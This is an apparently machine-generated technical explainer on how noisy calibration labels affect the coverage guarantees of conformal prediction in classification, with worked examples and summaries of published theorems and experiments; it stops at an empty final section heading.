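# Conformal prediction coverage guarantees when calibration labels are noisy

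## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and for which label?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of possible answers, and the set contains the right answer at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%. A clear photograph of a fox squirrel might get the one-label set {fox squirrel}, while a murky one might get a set of four or five small mammals. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues pioneered the method. It works with any classifier, good or bad, and makes very few assumptions about the data. But it needs a batch of labelled examples, and the standard theory assumes that those labels are right.

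### The procedure and its proof

Most users run a version called split conformal prediction, which goes back to 2002 according to Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. It has five steps:

1. Train a model on one part of the data.
2. Set aside n further labelled examples that the model has never seen. These form the calibration set, and their only use is to set a threshold.
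3. Choose a score s(x, y), a number that is large when label y fits input x badly according to the model. Compute it for every calibration example, using the recorded label.
4. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The half-brackets mean "round up", and α (alpha) is the miscoverage level, the rate of misses the user will accept.
5. For a new input x, compute the score of every possible label. The prediction set holds each label whose score is at most q.

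With n = 99 and α = 0.1, (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score, with nine calibration scores above it. A calibration set can be too small to give a finite threshold. With eight examples, the formula gives 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score. The threshold is then infinite, and every prediction set contains every label, which is valid but useless.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set contains the new example's label with probability at least 1 − α, if the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable. This probability is called coverage. Examples are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though they are not independent, since each card dealt changes what remains.

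The proof treats the model as fixed, so the same function s scores every example. The 99 calibration scores and the score of the new example with its right label are then 100 exchangeable numbers. If no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so its rank is 90 or lower with probability 90/100. Its rank is 90 or lower exactly when it is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score, which is the threshold. By step 5, the right label is in the prediction set if and only if its score is at or below the threshold. Coverage is therefore exactly 90%.

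For general n, the same argument gives coverage of ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1). *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) restates the result in this form. Coverage is never below 1 − α and, without ties, never more than 1/(n + 1) above it. The formula uses n + 1 because the new score is ranked along with the n calibration scores. With 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, using the 90th smallest score would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, which is too low, and the formula therefore gives the 91st.

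The proof does not assume that the model is accurate, but a poor model produces larger prediction sets. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that if the scores are pure noise, the sets become random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage.

### Two scores for classification

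Two scores dominate the literature on classification, and both start from the probabilities that a classifier outputs. The first is one minus the probability of the label:

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x).

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, call it the HPS score, for "homogeneous prediction sets". The second is the APS score, for "adaptive prediction sets". Rank the labels from most to least probable and add up the probabilities from the top until y is reached, y included. That sum is the score of y. (A randomised version counts only a random fraction of y's own probability, which helps to break ties.)

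Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.80 for HPS and 0.90 for APS, and the classifier receives two photographs, one fairly clear and one not.

| Label | Clear photo: probability | HPS | APS | Unclear photo: probability | HPS | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| fox | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
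| lynx | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the clear photo, both scores give {cat, fox}. For the unclear one, HPS includes all four labels and APS includes three. HPS uses only each label's own probability, whereas APS also takes into account the labels the classifier ranked above it. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, HPS gives the smallest sets on average but tends to miss too often on hard groups of inputs and too rarely on easy ones, and APS is a remedy for this. Both scores have the same guarantee. Label noise affects them differently, so the choice between them also matters when labels are noisy.

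### What the 90% averages over

The guarantee just proved is for marginal coverage, which is an average over inputs, labels and random draws of the calibration set, so it can hide poor coverage in some groups. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always contain the true label for group A and never for group B, marginal coverage is 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee.

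Label-conditional coverage is stricter because it requires the target rate within each true class. A medical classifier, for example, would have to reach that rate among patients with cancer and also among those without. To achieve this, calibration is run separately for each class. Each class gets a threshold from its own examples, and a candidate label enters the prediction set if its score is at most that label's threshold. This requires enough calibration data in every class. At α = 0.1, a class with fewer than nine calibration examples has an infinite threshold and so appears in every prediction set. The method also depends on the labels in a second way, because they determine which class's threshold each example helps set, so a mislabeled example is used to calibrate the wrong class.

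When inputs never repeat exactly, as with photographs or blood readings, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at each individual input without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews this result. To see why, take any input x and any label y, however implausible, and suppose that a tiny share of the data consists of exactly x with label y. A calibration set of ordinary size would almost never contain such a case, so a method valid for every data distribution would have to include y in its prediction set at x whether or not such cases exist. The same holds for every y, so each label would have to appear in the set at x at least 90% of the time.

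Coverage also depends on which calibration examples were drawn. Once they are drawn, the threshold is fixed, and so is the coverage rate on future examples, which may be above or below 90%. This rate is called calibration-conditional coverage. If the examples are independent and the scores have no ties, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For n = 99 and α = 0.1 this is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a user with 99 examples can easily end up with 86% coverage. With 1,000 examples the rate typically falls between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that many. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the probability of coverage falling more than Δ below the target is at most exp(−2nΔ²), which is under 1% for n = 1,000 and a shortfall of five percentage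 points. A user who wants high confidence in the rate can aim slightly above the target. These results require more than exchangeability. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that they also don't carry over to conformal methods that reuse the same examples for training and calibration.

The coverage guarantee describes a long-run rate, but users often want the posterior, which is the probability of each label given this input. If they knew the true posterior, they could add labels from the most probable down until the total reached 90%, and the resulting set would have 90% coverage for that particular input. Classifiers output numbers that look like a posterior, but training doesn't guarantee that they are close to it. Conformal prediction uses these numbers only to compute scores, so its guarantee holds even when they are wrong. However,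 the guarantee doesn't give probabilities for a single case. If a 90% procedure outputs the set {cat, fox}, that does not mean this animal has a 90% probability of being a cat or a fox, and the set gives no odds between the two. A well-calibrated classifier, whose "70% cat" predictions are correct 70% of the time, at least gives a number for each label. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention a procedure that ignores the input and outputs all labels 90% of the time and no labels the other 10%. It has 90% coverage, even though the full set always contains the true label and the empty set never does.

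### Which label the guarantee covers

So far "the label" has meant the true one, but calibration labels come from crowdworkers, doctors who disagree about the same image, data entry and sensors, and they can be wrong. Romano (2023), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, cites an analysis of ten heavily used datasets that found 3.4% of labels wrong on average, and 6% in the image collection ImageNet. Each example therefore has a clean label Y, which is the true one, and a noisy label Ỹ, which is the recorded one and may differ from Y.

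When the five steps are run on noisy labels, the calibration scores are s(X, Ỹ). The new example also has a noisy label, at least in principle, which is the one the same annotators would have given it. If the process that produces inputs and records labels is the same throughout, the n + 1 pairs of input and noisy label are exchangeable. The rank argument then applies unchanged, but to the noisy label, so the prediction set contains the new example's Ỹ with probability at least 1 − α.

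Coverage of the noisy label is sometimes the right goal, for example when a hospital wants to predict what its own coders will write down. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, distinguish earlier work with that goal from their own. Their work, like most of the literature on noisy labels, aims at clean coverage, which is the probability that the set contains Y. The proof has a gap for clean coverage because the clean score s(X, Y) of the new example may not come from the same distribution as the noisy scores that set the threshold, so its rank among them may not be uniform. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels*, say that corrupted labels violate the assumption of independent, identically distributed data. The noisy pairs satisfy this assumption among themselves, but adding a clean test pair violates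 it.

The size of the gap has a compact expression. Let F(t) be the share of examples whose clean label scores at most t, and F̃(t) the share whose noisy label does. With threshold q, clean coverage is F(q) and coverage of the noisy label is F̃(q). Calibration holds F̃(q) near 1 − α and leaves F(q) free, so the user's error is the difference

F(q) − F̃(q).

Sesia and colleagues call the corresponding difference within a class the "coverage inflation factor", and it can be positive or negative. Its size cannot exceed the share of wrong labels, because a set can contain one label and miss the other only when the two labels differ. If a tenth of the labels are wrong and the sets contain the noisy label 90% of the time, clean coverage is between 80% and 100%. Clean coverage is often higher than noisy coverage, with sets larger than necessary. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) found this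 in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* for noise that spreads the labels out.

### Kinds of label noise

How the label errors arise determines where in that range the clean coverage falls. In general, we can describe the errors by the probabilities that the recorded label is j when the true label is i and the input is x. The noise models differ in how much they let these probabilities vary across labels and inputs.

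Random flip noise has one parameter, ε (epsilon), which is the probability that the recorder replaces the label with one drawn uniformly from all K classes, including the original. A survey firm does this deliberately when it replaces one answer in twenty (ε = 0.05) with a random pick from the answer list to protect its respondents. With ten possible answers, only 4.5% of the records change, because one replacement in ten matches the original answer.

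Class-dependent noise lets the mislabelling rate differ between true classes, but the rate can't depend on anything else about the input. For example, the readers of scans at a clinic might record one abnormal scan in ten as normal and almost never make the reverse mistake. Einbinder and colleagues test a version of this, in which labels move from the rarest class to the most frequent, and note that it is not unusual in medicine. Class-dependence is a strong assumption, because it requires the readers to miss a large tumour as often as a faint one.

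Input-dependent noise drops that requirement. A volunteer who tags wildlife photographs may be nearly always right about sharp daylight shots but guess on blurry night shots. This is the most realistic of the models and the hardest to handle, because the rates can differ for every input and most inputs have only one recorded label.

Label noise differs from the two familiar kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between calibration and use, but the relation of label to input stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of MRI scans, where infants account for half the scans at calibration but only 5% in practice. In label shift, the mix of classes changes, as when flu becomes common in winter, but flu patients look the same as before. Label noise leaves the mix of inputs unchanged but, as Sesia and colleagues explain, changes the population behind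 each recorded label, so that the photographs labeled "cat" are mostly cats with some foxes among them. The standard remedy for covariate shift weights each calibration example by how much more common its input is in use than at calibration. Under label noise that ratio is 1 for every input, so the remedy has no effect.

Label noise is also harder to notice than distribution shift. After a shift, a developer can collect fresh labelled examples from the new setting and see coverage drop. Fresh labels from the same annotators contain the same kinds of errors, so coverage measured on them will be about 90% whatever the clean coverage is. Measuring clean coverage requires more accurate labels. Einbinder and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, each labelled by about 50 annotators. They treated the majority vote as the clean label and a single annotator's answer as the noisy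 label. The two differed on about 5% of the images.

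## When do noisy labels make the prediction sets too cautious?

Wrong labels usually raise the threshold, because a wrong label tends to fit its input badly and so gets a high score. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, about 100 scores lie above the threshold. If 50 of the labels are wrong and all 50 score above the threshold, then only 50 of the 950 correctly labelled examples lie above it, and the sets contain the true label for the other 900, or 94.7%. If the labelling errors are random, the same rate holds for new examples, so the sets are larger than the 90% target requires.

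Some wrong labels score low, however, and these pull the threshold down. Several theorems give conditions under which the upward pull wins.

### The coverage identity

Since clean coverage is F(q) and noisy coverage is F̃(q),

clean coverage = noisy coverage + [F(q) − F̃(q)].

This holds for every kind of noise, every score and every classifier. Averaged over calibration sets and without ties, noisy coverage is at most 1/(n + 1) above the target and never below it, so clean coverage lies between

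1 − α + E[F(q) − F̃(q)] and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) + E[F(q) − F̃(q)],

where E stands for the average over calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples these two limits are only a tenth of a percentage point apart, so almost any deviation from the target comes from the difference F(q) − F̃(q).

That difference depends only on the mislabelled examples. A prediction set can contain both the true and the noisy label, neither of them, or just one. The first two cases count equally towards F(q) and F̃(q), so they cancel, which leaves

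F(q) − F̃(q) = P(set contains only the true label) − P(set contains only the noisy label).

Noisy labels make the prediction sets too cautious when the sets contain the true label but miss the recorded one more often than the reverse. Suppose a photograph of a cat has the recorded label "lorry" and the prediction set is {cat, fox}. The set contains only the true label, so this example raises clean coverage above noisy coverage. If the recorded label is "fox", the set contains both labels and the error has no effect. If the cat looks so much like a fox that the set is just {fox} and the annotator also wrote "fox", the example lowers clean coverage relative to noisy coverage.

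### Noisy scores that are higher throughout

The most general sufficient condition in Einbinder and colleagues concerns the two score distributions. Suppose that

F̃(t) ≤ F(t) for every t.

The noisy scores stochastically dominate the clean ones when every percentile of the noisy scores is at least as high as the same percentile of the clean scores. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that clean coverage is then at least 1 − α, because F(q) is at least F̃(q) for any threshold q, which makes clean coverage at least as high as noisy coverage. The theorem also shows that if F is never more than u above F̃, clean coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) + u.

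The guarantee doesn't require dominance at every t, because only the difference at the threshold enters the identity. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues make this point in an appendix to *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026). Suppose the median score is 0.10 for clean labels and 0.08 for noisy ones, while the 90th percentile is 0.60 for clean labels and 0.75 for noisy ones. Dominance fails because the noisy median is lower. But with a 90% target, the threshold is about 0.75, well above the 0.60 that clean labels would give, so the sets are too large. With a 50% target, the sets would miss the true label too often. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also cite a theorem by Alaa, Ahmad and van der Laan under which the guarantee holds for all targets above a certain level, but they add that this level is hard to determine in practice.

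Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues study medical treatment, where nobody observes which treatment would have been best for a given patient, so an algorithm's estimate of the best treatment serves as the noisy label. These estimates can agree too well with the model that computes the scores, which makes the threshold too low. To correct this, they deliberately add noise by replacing the estimated label, with probability r, with a randomly drawn treatment. If random treatments score higher than both the estimated and the truly best ones, the threshold rises with r, and a large enough r guarantees coverage. The smallest sufficient r depends on unknown quantities, so a user cannot compute it. In a simulation with four treatments and a 90% target, one version of the method already had 97% coverage without added noise. Raising r from 0 to 0.1 increased the average set size from 1.49 to 1.63 treatments,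 and the share of patients whose set contained every treatment tied for best from 82% to 93%.

A user with only noisy labels can't compare F with F̃ to check whether dominance holds, so they need assumptions about the noise and the classifier that imply it. For example, if the classifier always gives the true label the lowest score, dominance holds under any label noise, because a wrong label always scores at least as high as the right one. Real classifiers don't always rank the true label first, and in many problems none could, because the input doesn't determine the label.

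### Noise that spreads the labels out

For classification, Proposition 2 of Einbinder and colleagues allows for uncertain labels and imperfect predictions. At every input, the noise must leave the probability of each class at least as close to 1/K as it was before, where K is the number of classes. It must also keep the classes in the same order of probability, so that the most probable true label is still the most probable recorded label, and so on down the list. If the prediction sets also consist of top-ranked labels, so that no label outside a set is more probable than a label inside it, then clean coverage is at least 1 − α.

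Random flips satisfy both conditions on the noise. For example, an input's three possible labels, A, B and C, might have true probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With ε = 0.3, the recorder keeps the true label 70% of the time and otherwise draws one of the three at random, which adds 0.1 to each label's recorded probability. The recorded probability of A is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.59.

| Label | True probability | Recorded probability | True minus recorded | Running total |
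|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.59 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 | +0.07 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.00 |

The set {A, B} contains the recorded label 83% of the time and the true label 90% of the time. A user who wants 90% coverage at this input and sees only recorded labels has to add C, even though {A, B} is already enough.

The proof uses the running totals in the last column. Each total is clean coverage minus noisy coverage for the set that stops at that row. Labels with a true probability above 1/K lose probability to the noise and raise the total, while labels below 1/K gain probability and lower it. Since the labels are ranked by probability, the total rises first and then falls. It ends at zero because both probability columns sum to one, so it is never negative. A set of top-ranked labels therefore contains the true label at least as often as it contains the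 recorded label, and averaging over inputs gives the result. Because the comparison holds at each input separately, the noise can be stronger at some inputs than at others.

This argument fails without the condition on the sets. For example, the set {B, C}, which leaves out the most probable label, contains the recorded label 41% of the time but the true label only 30%.

With the HPS and APS scores, a prediction set consists of the labels that the classifier ranks highest. The condition therefore holds if the classifier ranks the labels in the same order as the recorded-label posterior, even if its probabilities are very inaccurate. A developer who has only noisy labels can approximate this ranking by training a model on many noisy examples. However, ranking all labels correctly at every input is hard when there are hundreds of classes.

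A more general version in the paper's appendix needs only that the differences between true and recorded probability, added up over the labels in the set, are not negative. For random flips this sum has a simple form:

ε × [P(the set contains Y) − (number of labels in the set)/K].

In the example it is 0.3 × (0.90 − 2/3) = 0.07, as in the table. The fraction on the right is the coverage of a set of the same size filled with labels at random. Averaged over all inputs, the formula implies that clean coverage exceeds noisy coverage whenever the prediction sets have higher coverage than random sets of the same sizes. Almost any useful classifier produces such sets, even if it often ranks the labels in the wrong order, so random flips almost always make the sets too cautious.

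There is also a limit to how far clean coverage can rise. For random flips and a classifier with the correct ranking, Corollary 2 of the same paper gives

1 − α ≤ clean coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) + ε(K − 1)/K.

The last term is the share of labels that actually change, which was 4.5% in the survey with ten possible answers. With a 90% target and 1,000 calibration examples, clean coverage in that survey can be at most 94.6%. Coverage gets close to this limit when the classifier is good and the sets are small, because a randomly chosen wrong label then almost always falls outside the set.

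Proposition 2 also includes a different upper bound, based on how much the noise changes the overall frequency of each class, and this bound is wrong as printed. If all classes are equally common, random flips leave their frequencies unchanged, so the bound would allow an excess of at most 1/(n + 1) however many labels are wrong. The 94.7% in the 1,000-example count at the start of this section contradicts that. The bound fails because it averages over inputs. An increase in the probability of "cat" at some inputs cancels a decrease at others, so the overall frequencies don't reflect the change. This error doesn't affect the lower bound or the formula for random flips, which follows from the comparison at each input.

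### Coverage within each class

Even if the noise makes the sets too cautious on average, some classes could still fall short. Sesia and colleagues therefore analyse label-conditional coverage. Write Fₖₗ(t) for the share of examples of true class l on which label k scores at most t, and F̃ₖₗ(t) for the same share among examples with recorded label l. Their coverage inflation factor for class k is

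Δₖ(t) = Fₖₖ(t) − F̃ₖₖ(t).

The function Δₖ compares the scores of label k on examples that truly belong to class k with its scores on examples that annotators labeled k. Let qₖ be the threshold for class k and nₖ the number of calibration examples with that recorded label. Theorem 1 of Sesia and colleagues states that coverage within class k is at least 1 − α + E[Δₖ(qₖ)] and, if no scores are tied, exceeds this bound by at most 1/(nₖ + 1). The theorem applies the coverage identity to each class separately and also makes no assumption about the noise.

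To find the sign of Δₖ, Sesia and colleagues assume class-dependent noise. The examples with recorded label k are then a mixture of the true classes. Let Mₖₗ be the probability that an example with recorded label k truly belongs to class l. Substituting the mixture into the definition gives

Δₖ(t) = sum over all l ≠ k of Mₖₗ × [Fₖₖ(t) − Fₖₗ(t)].

Suppose that 90% of the photographs with recorded label "cat" show cats and 10% show foxes. At a threshold of 0.80, the prediction set includes "cat" for 95% of the cats and 45% of the foxes. Coverage among the photographs with recorded label "cat" is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, which equals the target. Coverage among real cats is 95%, so Δ is five percentage points. The threshold has to be higher than it would be for cats alone because the foxes fit the label "cat" badly.

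Corollary 1 generalizes this. If Fₖₗ(t) ≤ Fₖₖ(t) for every threshold t and every pair of different classes k and l, then every term in the sum is at least zero, and coverage is at least 1 − α in every class. The condition means that each label tends to score lower on inputs from its own class than on inputs from any other. It concerns averages within classes, so it can hold even if the classifier ranks labels wrongly on many individual inputs. It also allows any pattern of confusion between classes, including patterns that push probabilities away from 1/K. Unlike Proposition 2 of Einbinder and colleagues, however, Corollary 1 doesn't allow the noise to depend on the input once the true class is given.

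Sesia and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to check this condition in practice. A developer can use noisy data to measure how the label "cat" scores on photographs labeled "fox", but those photographs are a mixture of foxes, cats and other things. Working out the scores on real foxes requires the proportions of that mixture, and finding them generally takes some clean labels or outside knowledge of the noise. The developer may have good reasons to believe that the sets are cautious, but cannot prove it from the noisy calibration set alone.

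### How large the excess is in experiments

The best-known test uses the CIFAR-10H images. Einbinder and colleagues took a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on 50,000 other images with clean labels. They drew 2,000 images at random for calibration, used one annotator's label for each, and computed APS scores. They then measured coverage of the true label on the remaining 8,000 images, and repeated the experiment 30 times. Coverage was 90%, the intended level, with clean calibration labels, and rose to about 93% with the single annotator's labels, about 5% of which were wrong. The sets were also larger. For one photograph of a car, clean calibration gave {car} and noisy calibration gave {car, ship, cat}.

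The rise could have been as large as five points, the share of wrong labels. It was only three, probably because human errors are not random. An annotator who mislabels a blurry cat tends to write "dog", and the prediction set often contains "dog" too. The classifier's accuracy fits this explanation. Its top guess matched the true label on 93% of the images and the annotator's label on 90%, and this three-point gap is also smaller than the share of wrong labels.

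These images do not meet all the conditions of Proposition 2. If 60% of annotators call a picture a cat and 40% call it a dog, and the truth is "cat", the noise raises the probability of "dog" from 0 to 0.4. With ten classes, 1/K is 0.1, so the noise moves that probability further from 1/K. The sets are cautious anyway. For images like this, it is enough that the set contains the majority answer, because it then covers the true label with certainty and the recorded label with some lower probability.

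Later work has reproduced this excess caution. Sesia and colleagues drew one label per image in proportion to the annotators' votes, which gave the correct label 95.4% of the time, and found standard calibration too conservative with 500 to 9,500 calibration images. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) removes suspect labels before calibration by training classifiers on many random subsets of the data and dropping examples whose presence is associated with higher error. This cut the noise in CIFAR-10H from 4.6% to below 0.9%, and the resulting prediction sets were smaller than those from the noisy labels at every calibration size. Some of the reduction in size may have come from dropping hard images with correct labels, which also lowers the threshold. But with the larger calibration sets, coverage of the true label was still above 90%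 after cleaning, so the original prediction sets were larger than necessary.

Simulations allow a closer comparison with the theory because the experimenter controls the noise. Einbinder and colleagues generated 60,000 examples with 100 normally distributed features and ten classes, drawing each label from known probabilities that depend on the features. They replaced 5% of the training and calibration labels with a different label chosen at random, but kept the test labels clean. They trained a neural network on 50,000 examples and randomly split the other 10,000 evenly between calibration and testing, 100 times. They also ran the procedure with an "oracle" classifier, which uses the known probabilities. At a 90% target, the oracle's coverage of the clean labels rose to about 94%, just under the theoretical maximum of 95%, and the neural network showed a similar rise. Random errors rarely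 fall inside a small prediction set, so almost every one pushes coverage further above the target.

More calibration data does not remove this excess. Sesia and colleagues simulated four classes with randomly flipped labels (ε up to 0.2) and found that the size of standard prediction sets barely changed as the calibration set grew. A larger sample brings the threshold closer to the 90th percentile of the noisy scores, but that percentile is too high. The sets shrink only if the user corrects for the noise or obtains better labels. For numerical outcomes, *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) describes the same pattern, with intervals that cover too often and become very wide.

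In the ten-class simulation, Einbinder and colleagues also tried label errors that follow the oracle's confusions, so that similar classes are mislabeled as each other more often. None of their guarantees covers this case, but the prediction sets were again too cautious. But when they moved labels from the rarest class to the most frequent one, coverage fell.

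## When do noisy labels make the sets miss the true label too often?

Noisy labels lower coverage of the true label when the recorded labels are easier for the model to predict than the true ones. The wrong labels then get low scores, so the threshold is too low and the prediction sets are too small. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, about 900 scores lie at or below the threshold. Suppose 50 labels are wrong, all 50 score below the threshold, and the true labels of those examples score above it. The sets then contain the true label for only about 850 of the 1,000 examples, or 85%.

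By the coverage identity, clean coverage is lower than noisy coverage whenever the sets include the noisy label but miss the true one more often than the reverse. This can happen when labelling errors mostly run in one direction, or when the labeller makes the same mistakes as the model.

### Errors in one direction

Suppose the readers at a clinic record a diseased scan (class 0) as healthy (class 1) with probability 0.3 and never make the reverse mistake. If a scan has a 0.6 probability of being healthy, the probability that it is recorded as healthy is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72. The set {1} then contains the recorded label 72% of the time but the true label only 60% of the time. If all scans were like this one and the target coverage were 70%, the sets would be {1}, and their coverage of the true label would be ten points below the target.

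These errors make the labels look more certain than they are, because they move the probability of class 1 further from 1/2. Random flips would have moved it closer. At a 90% target, {1} is not enough for this input, so the set has to include both classes. If the true probability were 0.86 instead, the recorded probability would be 0.902, and {1} would appear to meet the 90% target while containing the true label only 86% of the time.

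The same readers make the sets too cautious for inputs where disease is likely. If the true probability of class 1 is 0.1, the recorded probability is 0.37, and the set {0} contains the recorded label 63% of the time but the true label 90% of the time. Over all inputs, clean coverage minus noisy coverage is

0.3 × [P(true class 0, set is {0}) − P(true class 0, set is {1})].

One-sided errors therefore reduce overall coverage if diseased patients get the set {healthy} more often than the set {diseased}. This can easily happen when a disease is rare and hard to see on a scan.

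### Errors that the labeller shares with the model

Suppose the model's top label is right 80% of the time, but the labeller finds the same cases confusing and often makes the same mistake, so the recorded label matches the model's top label 95% of the time. Then the model and the labeller must give the same wrong answer on at least 15% of the examples.

Suppose a label's score is its rank, so the model's top label scores 1, the next scores 2, and so on. Since 95% of the calibration scores are 1, the threshold for a 90% target is 1, and every prediction set contains just the top label. These sets contain the recorded label 95% of the time and the true label 80% of the time. With correct labels, only 80% of the calibration scores would be 1, so the threshold would be at least 2 and every set would have at least two labels.

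A continuous score such as HPS can do worse, because the threshold may fall among the scores of the top labels and leave some sets empty. Coverage can then be as low as 75% if exactly 15% of the labels are wrong. The developer sees no sign of this, because the model looks 95% accurate, the sets are small, and coverage looks correct on a test set from the same labeller.

Einbinder and colleagues simulated errors of this kind in a test they call "wrong to right". They took calibration examples that the classifier got wrong and replaced their labels with the classifier's own top choice, until 5% of all labels were wrong. At a 90% target, coverage fell to about 85% with HPS, the lowest possible with 5% of labels wrong, and to about 87% with APS. They also wrote an algorithm that searches for the most damaging label changes for a given score, but its changes lowered coverage no further than this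 rule did with HPS. Swapping labels between the classes that the classifier confuses most often lowered coverage only to about 89%.

Einbinder and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to this noise directly lowering the HPS score. Under HPS, misclassified examples tend to have the highest scores, so relabelling them reduces the number of scores above the threshold. Under APS, a misclassified example may already score below the threshold. In the unclear photo from the table of scores, "fox" ranks second and has an APS score of 0.57, against a threshold of 0.90, so changing the photo's label from "fox" to "cat" would not change the number of scores above the threshold.

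### The impossibility results

Einbinder and colleagues show in Proposition 3 that for any noise that changes the overall label frequencies, there is a score for which noisy calibration gives lower clean coverage than clean calibration would.

The proof constructs this score from the group A of labels that are more common among the recorded labels than among the true ones. Whatever the input, every label in A scores 0 and every other label scores 1, so the threshold is either 0 or 1. If at least ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ calibration labels belong to A, the threshold is 0 and every prediction set is A. Otherwise the threshold is 1 and every prediction set contains all the labels. Recorded labels belong to A more often than true labels do, so calibrating on noisy labels is more likely than calibrating on true labels to give a threshold of 0, and therefore prediction sets that can miss the true label.

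For example, suppose 85% of scans are truly normal, but readers record two-thirds of the abnormal ones as normal, so 95% of the records say "normal". A then contains only "normal". With 1,000 calibration scans and a 90% target, the threshold is 0 if at least 901 labels are "normal". With clean labels, about 850 would be "normal", so every set would contain both classes and coverage would be 100%. With the noisy labels, about 950 are "normal", so every set is {normal} and coverage is 85%.

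The proposition compares coverage under noisy calibration with coverage under clean calibration, not with the target of 1 − α. If the noise raised the share of normal scans from 50% to 51%, the threshold would almost certainly be 1 either way, and coverage would stay near 100%. Coverage falls below 1 − α only if the noise is large enough, according to a remark in the paper's appendix. The score is also artificial, because it ignores the input and depends on knowing the noise. But a classifier trained on the same faulty labels shares some of the score's bias, because it learns to give too much probability to labels that annotators overuse.

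A user who already has a score needs to know which errors are safe for it. Proposition A.1 addresses this for an arbitrary confusion matrix, which lists the probability Tⱼₗ that annotators record class j as class l. As before, Fⱼⱼ(t) is the share of examples of true class j whose own label scores at most t, and F̃ₗₗ(t) is the same share for recorded class l. The condition is

sum over all l of Tⱼₗ × F̃ₗₗ(t) ≤ Fⱼⱼ(t), for every class j and every t.

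Label errors can make the sets miss the true label too often when they move examples into classes that are easy for the model. Suppose at some threshold the sets contain "fox" for 70% of real foxes. Annotators record 30% of foxes as cats, and no other animals as foxes. The sets contain "cat" for 95% of the photographs recorded as cats. The left side for foxes is then 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.775, which is more than 0.70, so the condition fails. If annotators instead mistook the foxes for lynxes, and the sets contained "lynx" for only 40% of the photographs recorded as lynxes, the left side would be 0.61 and the condition would hold at that threshold.

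According to the proposition, clean coverage is at least 1 − α if and only if this condition holds, but the proof supports only the "if". Multiplying each inequality by the frequency of class j and summing gives F̃(t) ≤ F(t), the dominance condition that guarantees coverage. The proof derives the "only if" by requiring dominance for every mix of classes, with the score distributions held fixed. For a particular mix, other classes can make up for the foxes, so coverage may be adequate even when the condition fails. A user cannot check the condition anyway, as noted in the paper, because Fⱼⱼ depends on the true labels.

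### Rare classes

Coverage fell below the 90% target in the experiment where Einbinder and colleagues changed labels from the least frequent class to the most frequent one in their ten-class simulation. They moved on to the next rarest class when needed to make 5% of all labels wrong. Coverage fell with both the neural network and the oracle classifier, and APS again lost less coverage than HPS. The neural network had learned from training labels with the same errors, and the oracle used the probabilities of the recorded labels. Both therefore gave the most frequent class too much probability, so many of the wrong labels had low scores.

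Einbinder and colleagues report only marginal coverage for this test, which can hide very poor coverage in a rare class. Noisy labels make such a failure harder to find. For example, 50 of 1,000 calibration scans might be abnormal, but the readers recognise only the ten most obvious and record the other 40 as normal. The model misses the same 40 scans and gives each the set {normal}.

| | Truly normal | Truly abnormal | Recorded as normal | Recorded as abnormal |
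|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 950 | 50 | 990 | 10 |
| Scans whose set contains that label | 850 | 10 | 890 | 10 |
| Coverage | 89.5% | 20% | 89.9% | 100% |

The sets contain the recorded label for exactly 90% of all scans and for every scan recorded as abnormal. However, they miss the true label for 80% of the scans that are actually abnormal. This failure is hard to see even in overall coverage of the true labels, which is 86%.

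Calibrating each class separately doesn't help here, although it usually protects rare classes. The threshold for "abnormal" would come from the ten obvious scans, and the label would still score above it on the other 40. If the readers had instead overlooked abnormal scans at random, the ten recorded ones would be a fair sample of all 50, and their threshold would give at least 90% coverage for the whole class. This is why Sesia and colleagues must assume that, within a true class, the errors do not depend on the input.

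### How common is harmful noise?

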